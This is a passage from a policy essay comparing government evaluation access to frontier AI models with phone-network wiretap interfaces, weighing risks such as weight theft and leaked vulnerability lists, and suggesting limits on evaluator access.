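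### How evaluation access compares with a wiretap interface

There is a good argument that government testing of an AI model has little in common with tapping a phone network. The developer knows about every test, its staff can watch, and it can close the evaluator's account afterwards. A carrier has to keep its wiretap function ready in every network indefinitely, even if no orders come, while an AI developer can create an account for one model and delete it a month later. The Athens intruders relied on a function that nobody at Vodafone was watching, and it is hard to imagine an AI company forgetting that government testers are using its newest model.

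| | Wiretap under CALEA | Preview under the executive order | Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows about each use | The carrier and the agency | The developer and the agencies | The developer and the evaluators |
| Can the company refuse? | Only if the order is invalid | Yes, at some risk | No, once it is law |
| How long the access lasts | Permanently | Up to 30 days for each model | As long as the company builds covered models |
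| What an intruder could gain | Calls and target records | Test results, and the weights if officials hold a copy | Test results, plans, and whatever the evaluators' logins reach |

Access under the executive order is visible only to those involved. The company knows about each test, but the public cannot read the rules. CALEA's rules are public, though people do not hear about individual taps until later, if at all. Keeping the rules secret makes it easy to widen the permitted uses later, because no legislator or campaign group would notice the change.

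Supervision works only if the supervisors can object. The phone company employees who worked in the FBI's offices hardly restrained the bureau. AI company staff would be in a stronger position, because they would be working on their own premises and their employer would lose a great deal of money if the weights got out. But the officials they watched would belong to a department that can shut down the product. An engineer who sees an evaluator copying more than the test requires might hesitate to complain in the week before a release.

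Conversely, evaluators who spend years at one company may come to share its view of which risks are acceptable. That would make them worse at their job, but it would not give anyone an access point.

Officials keep what they have learned even after a company revokes their account. Under the executive order, a developer can decline the next preview but risks a reprisal. Under the SAFE AI Act, only the government could withdraw the evaluators. If officials copy the weights to their own computers, they could keep using the model after the company closes their account.

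The information the government holds is the closest parallel with the phone cases. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems that concentrate sensitive model details and information about cyber threats. The executive order adds to this information by creating a clearinghouse where agencies and companies will share newly discovered software flaws and coordinate repairs. Unlike the phone numbers exposed at the FBI, a stolen list of unrepaired flaws would let a thief attack other networks the same day.

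AI companies would have most of this material even without government access, because they keep their weights, test their own models and store lists of the flaws those models find. A capable spy service will try to break into the companies whatever Congress does. Government evaluation would give more people logins and, in some designs, create a second copy of the material. Evaluators would still need to take their results with them, but a second copy of the rest is easy to avoid if they work on the company's computers, can question the model but not download it, and leave the company a log of their work.

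*Frontier Act section by section* (2026), a July summary of the FRONTIER Act from Trahan's office, lists unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident". A new official at the Commerce Department would receive reports of such incidents. Trahan has since revised the bill. A duty to report thefts would work better if the government also had to tell developers promptly when someone broke into its copy of their test results.
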